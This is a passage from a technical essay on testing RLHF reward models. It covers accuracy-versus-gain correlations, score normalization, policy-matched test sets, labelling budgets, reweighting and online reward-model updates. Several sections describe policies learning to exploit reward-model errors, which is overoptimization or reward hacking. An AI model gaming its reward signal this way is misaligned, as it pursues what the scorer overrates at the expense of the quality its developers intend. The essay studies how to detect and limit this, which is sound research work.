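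Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models each, three times per combination, for 156 runs. They used RLOO with four responses per prompt and two passes through about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They measured accuracy on 500 of those prompts and on RewardBench 2 without its Ties domain. The Spearman correlations below are calculated from their published scores. The percentages in brackets are the share of the best available gain in gold reward that a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

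| Policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 (26%) | 0.29 (0%) | −0.24 (28%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 (18%) | 0.40 (0%) | −0.40 (24%) |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 (16%) | −0.18 (22%) | −0.89 (25%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 (3%) | 0.34 (3%) | 0.18 (6%) |

Harm-aware accuracy helped with the two Llama policies but hardly changed the correlations for the others. The reward models it chose for the Llama policies were the best ones, but only by small margins. For the 3B policy, the chosen reward model beat the next one by 0.4 points, or two prompts out of 500.

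Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 made the prediction worse for every policy. For OLMo, the ranking was almost the reverse of the training results. The gold reward relabelled the benchmark's responses, so the original labels don't explain this. Shang and colleagues attribute the decline to the change of prompts, but the responses changed too, and RewardBench 2 items have three worse responses instead of one. The labelled responses in both tests came from other models, so the comparison doesn't show what accuracy on the policy's own outputs would have predicted.

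A reward model can have similar accuracy for two policies but improve one and damage the other. Of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward produced the largest gold gain with OLMo, but with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the gold reward collapsed, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained policy to the starting one in only 0.9% of comparisons. Training with it also failed on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where all 12 other reward models produced large gains. Its ordinary accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8% in every case, and its harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for OLMo (85.4%) as for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (85.0%).

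The choice of gold reward affected the results more than the choice of accuracy measure. When Shang and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model as gold, the correlation was 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy. Five of the 13 reward models came from the same Skywork series, and those five had the highest gold gains. As with the gold judges in the previous section, the gold reward may favour reward models that resemble it. The low correlations with ArmoRM may therefore understate how useful accuracy is, or the high ones with Skywork may overstate it.

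### Does normalization remove the variance effect?

A developer can increase the variance of a reward model's scores by multiplying them all by a constant, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this did not change their results. They point out that when variance is low, noise may dominate a gradient estimated from a few samples, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise too. Rescaling also keeps uneven gaps between scores in the same proportion. If we multiply B's scores in the three-response example until their variance equals that of A's scores, quality still starts to rise about four times as fast with A, because most of B's variance comes from the rare excellent response.

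GRPO usually makes a stronger adjustment by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in that prompt's group of responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, the advantages then depend only on which response scored higher. A and B would therefore produce identical updates from any pair. With larger groups, the relative gaps between scores matter, but their overall size still doesn't.

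Dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation makes a reward model's small score differences count as much as its large ones, whether or not they reflect quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing this division improved win rates on two chat benchmarks when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry style model, whose scores are noisy. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in the normalized update has a lower bound that grows as a prompt's reward variance falls. Normalization therefore turns part of the variance problem into an accuracy problem, because the reward model needs to rank two responses correctly even when their scores barely differ.

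In the experiment behind the last Pythia-1B row above, Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance, so that all six started training with the same average variance. The correlation between on-policy accuracy and gold gain rose from 0.03 to 0.54, while the correlation between the original variance and gold gain fell from 0.43 to 0.31. Both changes are in the direction we would expect if equalizing the variance made accuracy matter more, but six reward models are too few to establish either change.

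These runs were also short, with at most three passes through the prompts, and the theory mostly concerns how fast a policy improves at first. In a longer run, a reward model with large but misleading score differences has more time to make the policy worse. *Discretizing Reward Models* argues that when a reward model gives different scores to equally good responses, the policy can learn to exploit the difference. Such differences raise the reward variance just as useful ones do, and distinguishing the two requires labels on the policy's outputs.

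## Building a test set from the policy's own outputs

Two published benchmarks partly test reward models on labelled samples from a policy. One is the part of PPE that uses answers known to be right or wrong, described in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. Its 2,555 prompts come from five tests with checkable answers, such as MATH and the programming test MBPP Plus. Each prompt has 32 sampled responses, each labelled right or wrong by the test's own standard. All the mistakes arose naturally rather than on request.

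The responses come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. A developer whose training run starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct could use that model's responses as a test set for the first step, but the set would not include anything the policy writes once it starts training against the reward model. For other developers, none of the four models is the policy they are training.

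*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* presents PPE as the first reward model benchmark explicitly linked to human preferences after RLHF. To establish the link, LMArena sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had nine reward models choose among these responses, then used DPO to train a separate copy of the policy on each model's choices. People compared the resulting policies in 12,190 blind votes. Calculated from the published scores, the Pearson correlation between the policies' ratings and the reward models' accuracy is 0.60 for telling correct responses from incorrect ones and 0.71 for predicting human votes on hard prompts. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only nine reward models. All the samples came from the policy before training, so no reward model scored the outputs of a policy trained on its choices.

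Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built the other benchmark, *RMB*, from the responses of 14 language models, which they chose to cover public leaderboards from top to bottom. GPT-4 Turbo scored each response out of five. The benchmark includes both ordinary pairs and best-of-n lists. Each list has one winner and at least two losers, and a reward model gets credit for a list only if it scores the winner above every loser.

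Reward models do worse on the lists than on the pairs. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B orders 78.1% of the helpfulness pairs correctly but passes only 62.7% of the lists. However, a model that gets each of two independent comparisons right 78.1% of the time would get both right 61% of the time, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the lists contain harder responses. The lists also don't reproduce best-of-n on a policy, because a list can mix responses from several models, and GPT-4 Turbo's scores determine the winner, not the reward model's.

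To check the benchmark, *RMB* had reward models select the best of five responses, either from one model or from five small ones. The benchmark's ranking of reward models correlated positively with the results, and its lists generally predicted the results better than its pairs did. The researchers did not pool responses from large models, because reward models tended to favour one particular model's responses. This bias has less effect when all the responses come from a single policy, which is a reason to sample from only one. They also did not test with PPO, which they considered too slow and unstable.

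### Fresh preference data at laboratories

Some developers already collect labels on their latest policy's outputs, though mainly to train the reward model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta gathered new preference data with the latest version of its chat model before each new round of tuning. Meta did this because each improvement to the chat model changed its responses, and the reward model's accuracy can drop quickly if it isn't trained on the new kind.

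*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how chat models were repeatedly improved in production. The developers retrained the reward model as each batch of preference data arrived and tested each version on earlier and later batches. On batches that came after its training data, a reward model ordered about 55–60% of pairs correctly in "static" data and 50–55%, barely better than guessing, in "interactive" data.

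Adding a batch to the training data consistently improved accuracy on that batch, and accuracy on older batches stayed the same or rose slightly. From the September reward model to the December one, accuracy on all the data up to late December 2024 rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for static data and from 57.3% to 65.0% for interactive data. These gains can't all be attributed to changes in the policy, since new batches may also bring new prompts and labellers. They still show that a reward model can do badly on data collected after it was trained.

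Developers can use the same labels for both testing and training if they score each new batch with the current reward model before adding it to the training data. This adds almost no work. If the latest policy wrote the responses, as in Meta's procedure, the batch is also a policy-matched test set.

Fresh comparisons can change what a reward model learns even when it has unlimited data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that generated its training pairs, because a single score per response can't represent every pattern of preferences. In an invented example, people prefer response A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. If 90% of the policy's outputs are B and the rest are split evenly between A and C, most comparisons involve B. A usually wins these and C usually loses, so the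 fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C about 98% of the time. If only 2% of the outputs are B, and the rest are again split evenly, most comparisons are between A and C, and the fitted model predicts that A beats C 42% of the time. The two reward models rank A and C in opposite orders, although people's preferences are the same. A preference model that reads both responses together avoids this problem in the ideal case, but with limited data it can still depend on the policy.

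### A procedure

For a developer who wants to test reward models on the policy in training, the experiments in the earlier sections suggest these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts from the training set, keep them out of the reward model's training data, and use the same prompts at every checkpoint.
2. Sample about five responses per prompt from the starting policy, with the same sampling settings as in training, and do the same at several later checkpoints.
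3. At each checkpoint, draw a larger batch, such as 64 responses per prompt, and add the ones that each candidate reward model scores highest.
4. Label the responses without using any of the candidate reward models, and don't tell the labellers which checkpoint or selection produced each response.
5. Report accuracy separately for each checkpoint and each level of reward.
6. Repeat the sampling and labelling as the policy changes.

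If the prompts stay the same throughout, any change in accuracy comes from the responses. Mixing early and late responses in one labelling session also prevents a gradual change in the labellers' standards from being mistaken for a change in the reward model.

Sampling from the starting policy alone is probably not worth much effort, because Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from it. The argument for the procedure depends on the later checkpoints and the high-scoring responses, which their comparison of response sources did not include.

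The high-scoring responses make it harder to compare reward models fairly. In the noise model, reward model A's accuracy fell from 75% on random pairs to 66% on pairs of responses that A itself had picked as the best of 16. An equally good reward model B, with independent errors, would still order about 72% of those pairs correctly. B looks better because picking the responses A scored highest selects for A's errors but not for B's. If B had picked the responses, A would look better. The developer should therefore include equal numbers of responses picked by each candidate reward model and report results for each group separately.

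A test set can also favour a reward model that was used to build it. If the developer discards pairs to which reward model A gives nearly equal scores, A will look more accurate than it is, because it is most often wrong on those pairs. Labels from a judge trained on the same preference data as A would also make A look more accurate, since the two are likely to make the same mistakes.

Later checkpoints are harder to use because they exist only after the policy has trained with some reward model. A policy trained with reward model A has learned to write what A overrates, and its outputs may contain nothing that reward model B overrates, so finding B's weaknesses takes a run with B. The developer could do a short pilot run with each candidate. A tenth of one of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs would take about 77 GPU-hours. Selecting high-scoring responses from the starting policy takes less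 compute, but best-of-16 sampling from that policy did not reveal the PPO failures in the same experiment, so it can't fully replace a pilot. A short pilot may also end before overoptimization begins.

If the developer completes a full run with every candidate reward model, evaluating the trained policies is a more direct way to choose between them. A labelled test set can still help the developer check whether the reward model was at fault when a run goes badly, decide whether to stop a run, or choose a reward model for the next version of the policy.

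For the fifth step, the developer can sort pairs by the average score of their two responses and divide them into perhaps four bands. An overall average could hide a failure in the highest band, which matters most as training continues. LMArena's results also support looking at the weakest group. When it combined accuracy across prompt categories, giving priority to the lowest scores best predicted the trained policies' ratings, with a correlation of up to 0.80. LMArena attributes this to a policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any one category.

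If two laboratories followed this procedure, their accuracies couldn't be compared, because each would have tested on different responses. A laboratory could publish its labelled outputs, but they would be matched only to its own policy. Static benchmarks are therefore still better for public comparison. But a developer choosing a reward model for one policy only needs to compare the candidates on the same responses.

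### What the labels cost

With $n$ independent pairs and an accuracy of $a$, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For an accuracy of 75%, 800 labelled pairs give a margin of 3 points either way. Five checkpoints therefore need about 4,000 pairs. Some of the comparisons that a developer wants to make are less precise than that:

| Quantity, with 800 pairs per checkpoint | Margin, points |
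|---|---|
| Accuracy at one checkpoint | 3.0 |
| Difference between two reward models that disagree on 20% of the pairs | 3.1 |
| Change in accuracy between two checkpoints | 4.2 |
| Accuracy in one of four equal reward bands | 6.0 |

Reducing the margin of error at one checkpoint to one point would take about 7,200 pairs. Good reward models often differ by only a few points, so 800 pairs will reveal a serious failure but may not show which of two good models is better.

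The calculation treats the pairs as independent. Five responses to a prompt make ten pairs, so 80 prompts would yield 800 pairs, but each response would appear in four of them. Because of this overlap, the true margin of error would be wider than 3 points. 80 prompts might also miss whole types of request.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives a rule for the related problem of dividing a budget between prompts and responses when estimating a policy's average result. If each new prompt uses a fixed amount $c_p$ of the budget and each response to it uses $c_r$, the best number of responses per prompt is $(c_p/c_r)^{2/3}$, or one if that is larger. The paper's budget is for computing, but labelling time has a similar structure. If a labeller needs ten minutes to understand a problem and two minutes to judge each response,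 the rule gives about three responses per prompt. The rule minimizes a bound on the error of an average, not the error of a ranking of reward models. Wen and colleagues measured how well accuracy predicted such a ranking, and generally found extra responses more helpful than extra prompts.

Labelling time varies widely by task. Where a program can check the answers, labelling takes almost no human time. At five minutes per pair and two labellers for each, 4,000 pairs would take about 670 hours. Olympiad solutions take two and a half hours each at Hard2Verify's rate, so 4,000 pairs with no shared responses would take 20,000 hours. Labels are therefore hardest to obtain where the policy is strongest, and its mistakes there are also the hardest for a reward model to catch.

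Cheaper labels contain more errors, and these distort the result. On random pairs from RMB, GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with people's on 75.4% for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. If a share $q$ of the labels is correct and label errors are unrelated to the reward model's errors, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.75$, a reward model that is 90% accurate would appear to be 70% accurate, and one that is 80% accurate would appear to be 65% accurate. The difference shrinks from ten points to five, so the developer needs about four times as many labels to detect it.

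Label quality can also change over a run. If the policy's responses became harder to judge and $q$ fell from 0.9 to 0.8, a reward model's measured accuracy would fall from 78% to 71% even if its true accuracy stayed at 85%. A developer could estimate $q$ by having specialists relabel a small sample from each checkpoint, then correct for the change. The correction fails if the labels and the reward model share errors, because measured accuracy will then be too high.

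### Reweighting old labels

A developer might hope to avoid new labels by giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy is likely to write. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that wrote the labelled responses and $\pi$ the current one. If $c_i$ is 1 when the reward model orders pair $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, an estimate of its accuracy on the current policy's outputs is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i|x_i)\,\pi(y_i'|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i|x_i)\,\pi_0(y_i'|x_i)}$$

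If the current policy is three times as likely to write each of the two responses as the model that originally wrote them, the pair gets a weight of 9 (3 × 3). A developer with both models' parameters can compute these probabilities exactly, without sampling or labelling anything.

This works only while the two policies are close. As they move apart, a few pairs get most of the weight, and the estimate becomes as noisy as one from a much smaller test set. The effective number of pairs is roughly $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. To see how quickly it falls, suppose that the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_0$ is normally distributed and that the KL divergence, $D$, is the same for every prompt. On average, $n$ pairs are then worth about $n e^{-4D}$:

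| KL divergence, nats | Effective pairs out of 800 | Old pairs needed for an effective 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 536 | 1,200 |
| 0.25 | 294 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 15 | 44,000 |
| 2 | Less than 1 | 2.4 million |

At one nat, new labels are far cheaper than reweighting, and a PPO run can go far beyond the end of this table.

The effective number can also be high when the method has failed. Suppose that 99% of the current policy's responses contain a phrase that never occurs in the old ones, and that its other responses are distributed as before. Every old pair then has the same weight, 0.0001, so the formula counts all 800 pairs as effective, even though the estimate describes only the responses without the phrase. The average weight should be close to 1 when the old pairs cover what the current policy writes, but here it is 0.0001. A developer can compute both numbers at every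 checkpoint and order new labels when the average weight is far from 1 or the effective number is too low.

For best-of-n, the weight is the density derived earlier, $nu^{n-1}$, which depends only on a response's rank $u$. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this weight for models behind an API, where a developer can sample responses but can't see their probabilities. For each prompt, they estimate the rank of one labelled response by comparing its score with the scores of a pool of unlabelled samples.

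Their method estimates the true quality of the responses that best-of-n returns, which is more useful than pairwise accuracy to a developer who only wants to use best-of-n. A second model first predicts the quality of the selected responses, and the weighted labels then correct its predictions. In a simulation with n = 256, the predictions alone were off by 0.369, while the corrected estimate was off by 0.003.

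Reweighting still becomes less precise as n grows. In the simulation, the 95% interval of the corrected estimate widened from 0.052 at n = 8 to 0.455 at n = 256. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore suggest computing a lower confidence bound on each n's improvement over a single sample, choosing the n with the highest bound, and not using best-of-n if no bound is above zero. In a test on GSM8K that showed overoptimization, this rule chose a harmful n less often than choosing the n with the highest estimate did.

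### Separating the sources of error

Tang and colleagues' theory helps to show which problems more labels can solve. Developers measure a policy's success as its average reward minus the KL penalty, using an imperfect reward model and a limited number of responses. Tang and colleagues bound the difference between this measurement and the value that the true reward and the exact penalty would give. Their bound is the sum of three terms:

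$$(1+2\lambda\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right) \;+\; C\sqrt{L} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,|\ell-\ell^{\tau}|$$

It applies to rewards between 0 and 1 and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for a policy fixed in advance.

The first term is the sampling error from using $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each. It is about 0.09 with 500 prompts, eight responses per prompt, no KL penalty and $\delta = 0.05$. Adding responses per prompt reduces only the smaller part of this error, because the larger part comes from the limited number of prompts.

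The last term comes from the training code, which often limits the log ratio $\ell = \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$ so that rare extreme values don't destabilize training. The limited version, $\ell^{\tau}$, gives a slightly different penalty from the intended one, and no amount of data removes the difference. A small $\tau$ reduces sampling error but increases this term.

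The middle term covers the reward model's errors. $L$ is the model's average squared error on its training distribution, and $C$ measures how much that error could grow on the policy's outputs. $C$ is 1 if the policy's outputs are distributed like the training data. Tang and colleagues show that $C$ is at most the product of two factors, one for the change of prompts and one for the change of policy.

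Both factors can be large. If 5% of the prompts in the preference data are mathematical but half of those in policy training are, the prompt factor is about 2.3. The policy factor is about 2.9 for best-of-16 if the preference data came from the starting policy. With a typical error of 0.1 on the training distribution, the middle term would be $2.3 \times 2.9 \times 0.1$, or about 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The real error could be much smaller, because the bound covers the worst case for where the reward model fails. Developers also can't normally calculate $L$, since pairwise labels don't give the true reward of each response.

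The theory is therefore more useful for diagnosis than for prediction. A developer can remove the prompt factor by taking the preference prompts from the policy's training set, and reduce the policy factor by using recent responses. For a developer with no labels on the policy's outputs, $C\sqrt{L}$ gives only an upper limit on the average error on those outputs. A policy-matched test set lets the developer measure that error directly, though pairwise labels show only errors in ranking.

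Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, derives a different bound, on the gap between a model's average loss on fixed responses and on its own outputs. The gap depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of responses. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap can be no larger than this distance. (Razeghi's version is twice as large and also covers negative losses.)

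The bound guarantees very little when applied to a reward model's errors. The distance between the starting policy and best-of-16 is already about 0.78, so the bound would allow accuracy to change by at least 78 points. In the noise model, accuracy changed by nine points. A static benchmark can still be informative when the distance is large, but experiments are needed to show that it is.

Razeghi also notes that fixed responses can miss behaviour such as asking a clarifying question, refusing, or giving a restricted answer. If a policy learns to respond to vague requests with questions, a benchmark whose responses all attempt an answer can't show whether the reward model overrates those questions. In a conversation, the policy's earlier replies influence later turns, so a test of single replies could miss errors that build up over several turns.

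### Updating the reward model during training

A developer could try to keep the reward model up to date instead of measuring how its accuracy changes. Training it on fresh preference data does this but requires new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step without new labels.

R2M gives the reward model both the text of a response and the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes as it processes the text. A small added component combines these hidden states with the reward model's own representation. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as better, and trains the added component and the final scoring layer on these pairs. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, so this training adds little computation.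 A second training objective encourages larger differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt.

With RLOO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 38.2%. The responses also became about 8% shorter, so added length doesn't explain the gain. In a summarization task with a smaller policy, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

The hidden states seem to matter more than the updates alone. When the researchers updated only the scoring layer on the reward model's own choices, the AlpacaEval win rate rose only to 31.8%, and the summarization win rate fell to 66.9%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 26.4%. Part of R2M's gain may come from larger differences between scores, which can speed up learning without making the ranking more accurate. However, removing the objective that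 encourages these larger differences lowered the win rate by only 2 points.

Because the reward model supplies its own labels, R2M has no direct way to correct a systematic error. If the reward model overrates apologies, the highest-scoring response to a prompt will often be apologetic, and the update will treat it as the better response. The hidden states might help if they contain information about quality that the reward model did not get from the text alone, but the procedure does not check the result against people's judgements.

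The reward model's accuracy on the UltraFeedback test set rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after training with the Llama policy. But the responses in that test set are fixed, so the improvement doesn't show that the reward model adapted as the policy's outputs changed. To check that, one could label outputs from several checkpoints of an R2M run and test the original and updated reward models on them. If the updated model's advantage grew at later checkpoints, it would be adapting to the policy. If both models overrated the same responses, the updates would have preserved the original model's errors.
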